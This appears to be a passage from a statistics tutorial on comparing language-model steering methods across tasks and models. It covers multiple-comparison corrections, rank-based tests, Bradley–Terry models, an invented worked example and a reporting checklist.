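Steering studies usually compare more than two methods. Xenos and colleagues compared Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) with six other activation methods, and seven methods make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, a test at the 0.05 level would have a 5% chance of producing a false winner for any given pair. If the 21 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false winner would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%.

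Tests on pairs aren't independent, because A against B and A against C both use A's scores. With normal noise of known size, the chance of at least one false positive among seven equally good methods is about 44%, still far above 5%. Demšar also uses the example of seven methods and 21 t-tests, and concludes that listing the significant pairs makes little sense.

### Three claims about one table

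With several baselines, "our method wins" can mean at least three things:

- It is the best method in most cells.
- It is better than each baseline.
- It is better than the strongest baseline in each cell.

Suppose a new method comes second in all 12 cells of a table with six baselines, and each baseline comes first in two cells. The new method beats every baseline by 10–2, with p = 0.039 each time, yet it is never the best. It is a good choice for someone who needs one method for every task, but someone who can try all seven on their own task will usually find a better one.

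A method can also have the most first places and still lose to every baseline. If it comes first in five of twelve cells and last in the other seven, its record against each baseline is 5–7. A method is sure to beat each baseline in more than half the cells only if it comes first in more than half of them.

The third claim is the hardest to establish, because the new method must beat the highest of the six baseline scores in each cell. If all seven methods are equally good, the highest baseline score will by chance exceed the new method's by about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise on average, and the new method will come first in only one cell in seven. Losing to the highest baseline is therefore only weak evidence against a method, and beating it is strong evidence in the method's favour. With its two extra settings fixed, CCS beat the highest baseline in 10 of 12 cells.

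### Variants that never reach the table

Researchers who try several versions of their own method get more chances to win than the baselines do. Suppose they try five variants, each exactly as good as the one baseline, and report the best variant in each cell. The highest of the six scores comes from one of the variants five times out of six, so the method has a 68% chance of winning at least 10 of 12 cells, compared with 2% for a single variant. If the researchers pick one variant for the whole table, the chance is at most 10%.

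This is the same kind of luck as picking the best of 14 steering strengths, but readers can't see it if the paper describes only the final version. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, point out that a proper correction would have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which they think is infeasible. Researchers can avoid the problem without counting variants if they choose the variant on some tasks and models and report its results on others.

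### Average ranks and the Friedman test

Demšar's recommended procedure for several methods starts with ranks. His example adds two more versions of the decision-tree program from earlier sections, for a total of four on 14 datasets. One is untuned, one has the setting m tuned, one has the setting cf tuned, and one has both tuned.

1. Rank the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.
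2. Average each method's ranks over the datasets. The untuned program gets 3.143, m alone 2.000, cf alone 2.893, and both together 1.964.
3. Use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
4. If they do, use the Nemenyi test to find which pairs differ.

For k methods with average ranks R on N datasets, the Friedman statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

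If all methods were equally good, every average rank would be close to 2.5 and the bracket would be close to zero. The squared average ranks add up to 26.105, so the statistic is 8.4 × (26.105 − 25) = 9.28. Demšar converts it to a more accurate statistic that follows an F distribution, which gives 3.69. This exceeds the critical value of 2.85, so the four versions are not all equally good.

The Nemenyi test declares two methods different if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

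CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The multiplier q adjusts for the number of pairs compared. It is 2.569 for four methods at the 0.05 level, so the critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The largest gap, between the untuned program and the version with both settings tuned, is 3.143 − 1.964 = 1.179. This is smaller than the critical difference, so the Nemenyi test can't identify which pairs differ, although the Friedman test shows that some of the methods do.

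### Comparing every method with one control

The Nemenyi test accounts for comparisons between all six pairs. Demšar also considers a narrower question, whether tuning improves on the untuned program, which involves only three comparisons. Dividing each gap by the standard error of 0.488 gives a z-score, which can be converted to a p-value.

Holm's procedure sorts the three p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

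| Compared with the untuned program | Gap in average rank | z | p | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned | 1.179 | 2.416 | 0.016 | 0.017 | Better |
| m tuned | 1.143 | 2.342 | 0.019 | 0.025 | Better |
| cf tuned | 0.250 | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.050 | Undecided |

Two versions now beat the control, although the data are the same. The first passes because fewer comparisons are tested. The Nemenyi test requires a z-score of 2.569 for every pair, while dividing 0.05 by three comparisons requires only 2.394. The second passes because Holm's thresholds rise, and its p-value of 0.019 would have failed against a fixed threshold of 0.017. If all six pairs had been tested, Holm's procedure on these rank gaps would also have found nothing, since its first threshold would have been 0.05/6 = 0.0083.

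Researchers must choose the control before they see the results. If they pick the worst method as the control afterwards, they have in effect searched all the pairs.

A paper that proposes a new steering method usually fits this design, with the new method as the control. With its extra settings fixed, CCS had sign-test p-values of 0.0005 against each of four baselines, 0.006 against difference-of-means and 0.039 against Linear-AcT. Holm's thresholds for six comparisons run from 0.0083 to 0.05, and all six p-values fall below their thresholds. The Bonferroni correction uses 0.0083 for every comparison, so the difference from Linear-AcT would not have been significant. All six p-values assume that the 12 cells are independent, which they aren't.

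The claim that CCS beats all six baselines doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons, because it requires all six tests to succeed. If one baseline is just as good as CCS, the test against it has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, so the chance of wrongly making the claim is also at most 5%. The correction matters when the researchers would have reported whichever baselines they happened to beat.

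Small tables often have too few cells for any result to pass a corrected sign test. With six baselines, a method needs at least eight cells to pass the first threshold, and with exactly eight it must win all of them against some baseline. Testing all 21 pairs of methods takes at least ten cells. For studies that need every pair, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) proposes more powerful procedures than Demšar's. It also shows how to adjust the p-values so that readers can compare each one directly with 0.05.

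### How a third method can change the verdict on two

Benavoli and colleagues object that with average ranks, the comparison of A and B depends on which other methods are in the table. To show this, they return to the two methods that each beat the other by 30 points on ten datasets. A direct test of those two gives p = 1. They then add three more methods to the comparison.

| Method | Score on datasets 1–10 | Rank | Score on datasets 11–20 | Rank | Average rank |
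|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 80 | 3 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 4 | 45 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 3 | 85 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 1.5 |

Adding three new methods makes B "significantly better" than A, even though A's and B's scores haven't changed. On the first ten datasets, all three new methods score between A and B, so B ranks four places above A. On the last ten, none of them does, so A ranks only one place above B. B's average rank is therefore 1.5 places better than A's, which exceeds the threshold of 1.4.

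Adding methods can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a sign test on A and B alone detected B's advantage 94% of the time. When three much better methods were added, the test on average ranks detected it less than 5% of the time. The gap between A and B stayed the same, but the threshold was √5 times as large.

The problem also occurs with real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a more elaborate version, hidden naive Bayes, on 54 datasets, each time including two other methods from a list of five. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of added methods and not with the other three.

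Their remedy is to test each pair directly, with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, and then correct for the number of tests. On Demšar's data, Wilcoxon tests against the untuned program give p = 0.007 for tuning m, 0.013 for tuning both settings and about 0.9 for tuning cf. Under Holm's procedure, tuning m and tuning both settings are again significantly better than no tuning. If all six pairs are tested, the smallest p-value falls below the threshold of 0.0083 only when the two ties are dropped, because splitting them raises it to 0.009.

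### Win rates against a pool

A win rate over all opponents has the same weakness as an average rank because the two are the same measure on different scales. A method's average rank is 1 plus the number of opponents times the share of comparisons it loses, counting each tie as half a loss.

Suppose B beats A in six of ten cells. A's developers then add a variant that scores slightly lower than A in every cell.

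| Methods in the table | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4/10 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% |
| A, B and the weaker A | 14/20 = 70% | 12/20 = 60% |

A moves into first place by beating its own variant ten times. This can happen unintentionally, since papers often include simplified versions of a new method to show which parts matter. Those versions belong in a separate table, or at least outside the ranking.

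Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found such reversals in published results for methods that classify sequences of measurements. When they replaced one weak method in the pool with another, DrCIF moved from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it, and the difference became significant. In the same field, *Bake off redux* (2023) reports that WEASEL 2.0 had more pairwise wins than either of two rivals but a worse average rank among all eight methods.

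### Comparisons that stay the same

To avoid this, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a grid with a box for each pair of methods. The box gives the mean difference, the wins, ties and losses, and the Wilcoxon p-value, none of which depends on the other methods. For example, the box for ROCKET against H-InceptionTime gives a mean difference in accuracy of 0.0008, 51 wins, 8 ties, 49 losses and p = 0.75. The grid lists the methods by average score. Adding or removing a method doesn't change the order of the others, but the scores must be on a common scale.

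They leave the p-values uncorrected because a correction would make the result for two methods depend on which others are compared. Adding methods doesn't change the Wilcoxon p-value for an existing pair, but it does change Holm's threshold for that p-value. In one test, they took four methods and added every possible set of four more from a list of 19. Depending on which methods were added, the original four showed four different patterns of significant pairs. They also point out that researchers who want to claim "no significant difference" from the best existing method could get that result by adding enough methods to the table.

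These are good reasons to print uncorrected p-values, but they don't remove the 44% chance of a false winner. The full grid can show uncorrected p-values and the number of tests, for readers who care about a particular pair. The paper's main claims should rest on a few comparisons that the researchers chose in advance and corrected with Holm's procedure. Adding methods to the grid then can't affect those claims.

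### The Bradley–Terry model

Another approach estimates a single strength for each method from all the wins and losses. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces this model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, though it takes its name from Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. If the strengths of methods i and j are πᵢ and πⱼ, the probability that i beats j is

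πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A method with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of cells. The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has run. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A should beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or in 80% of cells.

Software finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. This fails for a method that never loses, because a higher strength always fits better and the estimate becomes infinite. Fully tuned CCS would have this problem, since it beat all six activation baselines in every cell. Newman solves this by giving each method one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent.

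The basic model has no ties. Davidson's version adds a parameter ν and gives these probabilities:

- i wins: πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))
- i and j tie: 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Newman shows that ν is the odds of a tie between two equal methods. With ν = 0.5, equal methods tie a third of the time. With the same ν, if two methods have strengths 4 and 1, the stronger one wins 57% of the time, they tie 29%, and the weaker one wins 14%.

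In Davidson's model, ties are most common between methods of equal strength. Ties between steering methods may not follow this pattern. The ties at zero in AxBench occurred because both methods failed on the same hard concept, which can happen even when one method is much better on other concepts.

Wainer was surprised to find that Davidson's version fitted his data much worse than splitting or dropping the ties. He may have set the model up incorrectly. He labels the winning probability above as the probability of a win given no tie, but those probabilities should add up to 1 for the two methods, and his don't.

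### Win probabilities for five classifiers

Wainer's model is a Bayesian form of Bradley–Terry. It assumes that the logarithms of the strengths come from one normal distribution and estimates its spread. This pulls extreme estimates towards the middle and prevents infinite ones. The model gives a range of plausible win probabilities for each pair of methods.

In his main example, he compared five classification methods on 20 datasets. For some of the pairs, the table shows the first method's direct record and the model's estimate of how often it would win. The model splits ties between the two methods.

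| First method | Second method | Wins | Losses | Ties | Estimated win probability | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | LightGBM | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.40–0.63 |
| XGBoost | Support vector machine | 11 | 8 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.47–0.69 |
| XGBoost | Linear discriminant analysis | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.62–0.81 |
| XGBoost | Decision tree | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.76–0.90 |
| Support vector machine | Linear discriminant analysis | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.56–0.77 |

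XGBoost lost narrowly to LightGBM in direct comparisons, but the model ranks XGBoost very slightly ahead because it did better against the other three methods. The results of this approach therefore also depend on which other methods are included, though the effect on the win probabilities is usually small. When Wainer estimated them for three methods alone and again with 13 others included, half of the changes were between −0.02 and +0.03.

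The model's confidence is less stable, and its confidence about which of the same two methods was better rose when all 16 methods were in the pool. This is probably partly because the model treats the comparisons as independent. With five methods, the scores on one dataset decide all ten pairwise comparisons, so if XGBoost does unusually well on a dataset, it gets up to four wins from one piece of luck. Adding methods adds more such wins without adding datasets. This may also help explain why the model is overconfident about new datasets.

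### What one strength per method leaves out

The model gives each method a single strength for all cells, so it can't represent a method that is good at one kind of task and bad at another. If DiffMean beat prompting on six broad aims and lost to it on six exact markers, the model would give each a 50% chance of beating the other on any task.

It also can't represent cycles. Suppose a table has four cells for each of three kinds of task, and three methods finish in these orders:

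| Kind of task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three methods can form a cycle in which A beats B by 8–4, B beats C by 8–4, and C beats A by 8–4. The model's best fit gives all three equal strength, so it predicts a win probability of 50% for every pair, although the winner of each pair won 67% of the direct comparisons. Average ranks and pooled win rates also show a three-way tie. Printing the direct records beside the estimates, as in the table of classifiers, would reveal the cycle, and splitting the records by kind of task would explain it.

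## What does a full analysis of one small study look like?

Splitting a record by kind of task also helps when a study compares only two methods. The study in this section is invented, and small enough to check by hand. It compares method A, a new activation steering method, with method B, a written prompt. Both are tested on four tasks and three models, with three paired runs per cell, and a judge scores the responses from 0 to 100. The table gives A's average score minus B's.

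| Task | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | +9 | +7 | +8 | +8 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Keeping to a persona | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | +2 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +3.25 | +0.75 | +2.75 | +2.25 |

A won 8 of 12 comparisons, tied 2 and lost 2, with an average gain of 2.25 points. No task showed a gain close to that average, because A gained 8 points on one task and at most 1 on each of the others. A summary that gave only the win count and the average would be accurate, but it would lead most readers to expect a gain of about 2 points on their own task.

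### Tests over the twelve cells

The median difference is +1, less than half the mean. The result of the sign test depends on the two ties.

| Rule for ties | Record | p |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 8–2 | 0.109 |
| Split them evenly | 9–3 | 0.146 |
| Count them against A | 8–4 | 0.39 |
| Count them for A | 10–2 | 0.039 |

Only the last rule gives a significant result. Authors who write that A "matches or beats" B in 10 of 12 cells are using that rule, which treats a difference of zero as evidence for A.

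The Wilcoxon test comes closer to significance than the first three rules. The two zeros get rank 1.5 each, the four one-point differences get 4.5 each, the two two-point differences get 7.5 each, and the rest get 9 to 12. A's losses have ranks 4.5 and 9, and adding half of the zeros' ranks, 1.5, makes the smaller rank sum 15 and the larger 63. The smaller sum must be at or below the critical value, which is 13 for 12 differences, so the result just misses significance. SciPy, a widely used software library, has a function for this test that drops zeros by default and offers two other rules for handling them. All three rules give p-values of about 0.06 here, but the paper should still name the one it used.

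The differences have a standard deviation of 3.74, so the standard error of the mean is 3.74/√12 = 1.08. The t-interval is 2.25 ± 2.20 × 1.08, or about −0.1 to 4.6, which barely includes zero.

A bootstrap over the same cells gives an interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.4, which excludes zero. Researchers who computed both intervals might be tempted to report only this one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests bootstrap intervals in simulations and warns against using them for small evaluations. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for these twelve differences.

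Two tests give p-values of about 0.06 for the overall advantage. Calling it "almost significant" would overstate the evidence, because both tests treat the 12 cells as independent.

### Four tasks instead of twelve cells

A's lead varies much more between tasks than between models on the same task. The estimated correlation within tasks is 0.85, so the effective number of cells is 12/(1 + 2 × 0.85), or about 4.4.

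Averaging within tasks leaves four values, 8, 1, 0 and 0:

1. Their mean is still 2.25.
2. Their standard deviation is 3.86, so the standard error is 3.86/√4 = 1.93.
3. With four values, the t-interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side, or 6.1 points.
4. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −3.9 to 8.4.

Ibragimov and Müller justify this approach in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*. At the 5% level, a t-test on group averages remains valid even if some groups are much noisier than others, as long as the averages are independent and roughly normal. Here, three averages are near zero and one is 8, so they hardly look normal.

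With the other three averages unchanged, no gain on refusal could make this interval exclude zero. If A had gained 16 points there instead of 8, its average lead would have risen to 4.25, but the interval would have widened to between −8.2 and 16.7. The test is for whether A tends to be better across tasks, and a gain on one task isn't enough to show that.

### Leaving out refusal

Without the refusal task, A's average lead falls to 0.33 points, with 5 wins, 2 losses and 2 ties. Leaving out any other task raises the average lead to between 2.67 and 3 points, and leaving out any one model keeps it between 1.75 and 3. The result depends heavily on the refusal task and much less on any one model.

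Results from much larger datasets can also depend on a few comparisons. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing as little as 0.003% of the comparisons on a popular evaluation platform could change which model ranked first.

Run-to-run variation alone is unlikely to explain A's leads on refusal. Suppose the paired differences vary across runs with a pooled standard deviation of 2 points. The average difference over three runs then has a standard error of 2/√3 = 1.15, and A's refusal leads are six to eight standard errors above zero. The 3-point loss on truthfulness is much less certain. If the methods were equally good everywhere, about 11% of studies would still show a difference that large in at least one of the 12 cells.

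A's lead could still come from a judge biased toward A's way of refusing. Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when those scores closely match people's. Prediction-powered inference addresses this by having people score a sample of the responses, estimating the judge's bias from that sample and correcting the full results for it. For the refusal claim, the sample should include responses from both methods.

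### Counting only differences that matter

Suppose the authors decided before the study that differences of 2 points or less don't matter in practice and count as ties. A then has 3 wins, 1 loss and 8 ties. All three wins are on refusal, so this record describes the study much better than 8 wins out of 12 does.

With a margin of 1 point, A's record would be 5 wins, 1 loss and 6 ties. With a margin of 3 points, A's only loss would become a tie.

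Before choosing a margin, the authors need to know how noisy their scores are. With the run noise assumed above, two equally good methods would differ by more than 2 points in about one cell in 12, so a smaller margin would need more runs. Zhu and Zhang (2026) set the thresholds for their study, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, without knowing how noisy their measurements were. They required a judge's rankings to have an agreement of at least 0.99 when they repeated identical requests the next day. The agreement was 0.78, and they had to abandon that part of the project. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that their thresholds were out of reach.

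The authors can't claim that the methods are equal outside refusal, even though the other three tasks pass an equivalence test. The averages for those tasks are 1, 0 and 0, which give a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.3, inside the margin. But the authors would be leaving out refusal because it had the largest difference, and that makes the remaining tasks look more alike. They can still report the interval as exploratory.

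### What the authors could claim

The authors could defend this summary:

> On one refusal task, method A scored 7 to 9 points higher than method B on all three models. On the sycophancy, persona and truthfulness tasks, eight of the nine differences were within our margin of 2 points. Four tasks are too few to tell whether A would be better on average across other tasks (95% interval: −3.9 to 8.4 points).

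They could not claim that A is a better steering method than B in general, because almost all the evidence for that comes from one task.

They also couldn't yet claim that A is better at making models refuse harmful requests, because they have only one refusal test, with one set of prompts and one definition of success. It matters less that they noticed the pattern after seeing the results. Picking the largest of four noisy averages normally exaggerates its size, but refusal is so far ahead of the other tasks that the exaggeration here is negligible.

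### Which new data would help most

Adding tasks would improve the precision of the average lead far more than adding models or runs. The next table shows the precision predicted for other designs, based on the variances estimated from this study, including the assumed run noise. The last column gives the half-width of a 95% interval over tasks.

| Design | Runs per method | Standard error | Interval extends |
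|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks × 3 models × 3 runs (current) | 36 | 1.93 | 6.1 |
| 4 tasks × 3 models × 6 runs | 72 | 1.92 | 6.1 |
| 4 tasks × 6 models × 3 runs | 72 | 1.90 | 6.1 |
| 8 tasks × 3 models × 3 runs | 72 | 1.37 | 3.2 |
| 12 tasks × 1 model each × 3 runs | 36 | 1.18 | 2.6 |

Doubling the number of tasks nearly halves the width of the interval, while doubling the runs or the models barely changes it. Using twelve tasks, each on one model, would narrow the interval even more with no more runs than the current design, but would take more work to set up. These figures are rough because nearly all the variation between tasks comes from refusal.

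Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on real benchmarks. One was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each arithmetic problem, all generated from a template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. Ordinary confidence intervals were equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

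Problems from one source aren't always so alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Researchers can often estimate this loss of precision before they run anything. Results from ten earlier systems predicted it to within about 3% for a typical new system, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. For a steering study, the equivalent data would be published task-by-task differences between two similar methods.

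A pilot can serve the same purpose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used small pilots to decide whether to spend a budget on more questions, prompts or repeats. On a multiple-choice test, running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the plan based on the pilot. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge was the largest source of variation, so adding judges helped most. In the invented study, a second judge would be easy to add, since it could score the existing responses.

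The best new tasks also depend on the claim. The authors need new kinds of task to show that A is better in general, or several new refusal tests, with different types of request and ways of scoring, to show that it is better at refusal.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, followed up a similar pattern. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move, but two of the seven shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported results only from the new questions. A follow-up to the invented study could test refusal in the same way. If the lead reappears on new tests chosen in advance, the results will support a much stronger claim than the current ones do.

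Adding models would be the priority only if the authors wanted to claim that A's average lead on these four tasks holds for other models. The three model averages give a 95% interval from −1.0 to 5.5, which is also too wide to show whether it does.

### A reporting checklist

Authors who can easily rerun a study have many chances to find a version that favours their method. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number biases a model's estimates. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on choices such as the prompt and the model. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their plan before collecting the data, and that the plan state how many prompts and models they tried in pilots.

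The plan should also state the smallest effect the study could detect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, also calls for this. With four tasks that vary as much as these, A's true average lead would have to be about 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Step | Fix before seeing the results | Add afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it covers these cells, new models or new tasks | Narrower claims, if the results support only those |
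| Tasks and models | Full list, exact versions, reasons for excluding a cell | Any cell left out, and why |
| Methods | Baselines, tuning budget for each method, number of runs | Settings chosen by the tuning |
| Judge | Model, instructions, noise measured in a pilot | Human scores for a sample, a second judge |
| Differences | Scale and weights | Full table, with every run |
| Main result | One summary, one test, the unit of analysis, the smallest detectable effect | Median, win count and other secondary summaries |
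| Ties | Equivalence margin, rule for ties and zeros | Wins, losses and ties under other rules |
| Stability | Correction for multiple comparisons | Results without each task and each model |
| Surprises | Which analyses test the main claim | Other patterns, labelled exploratory |
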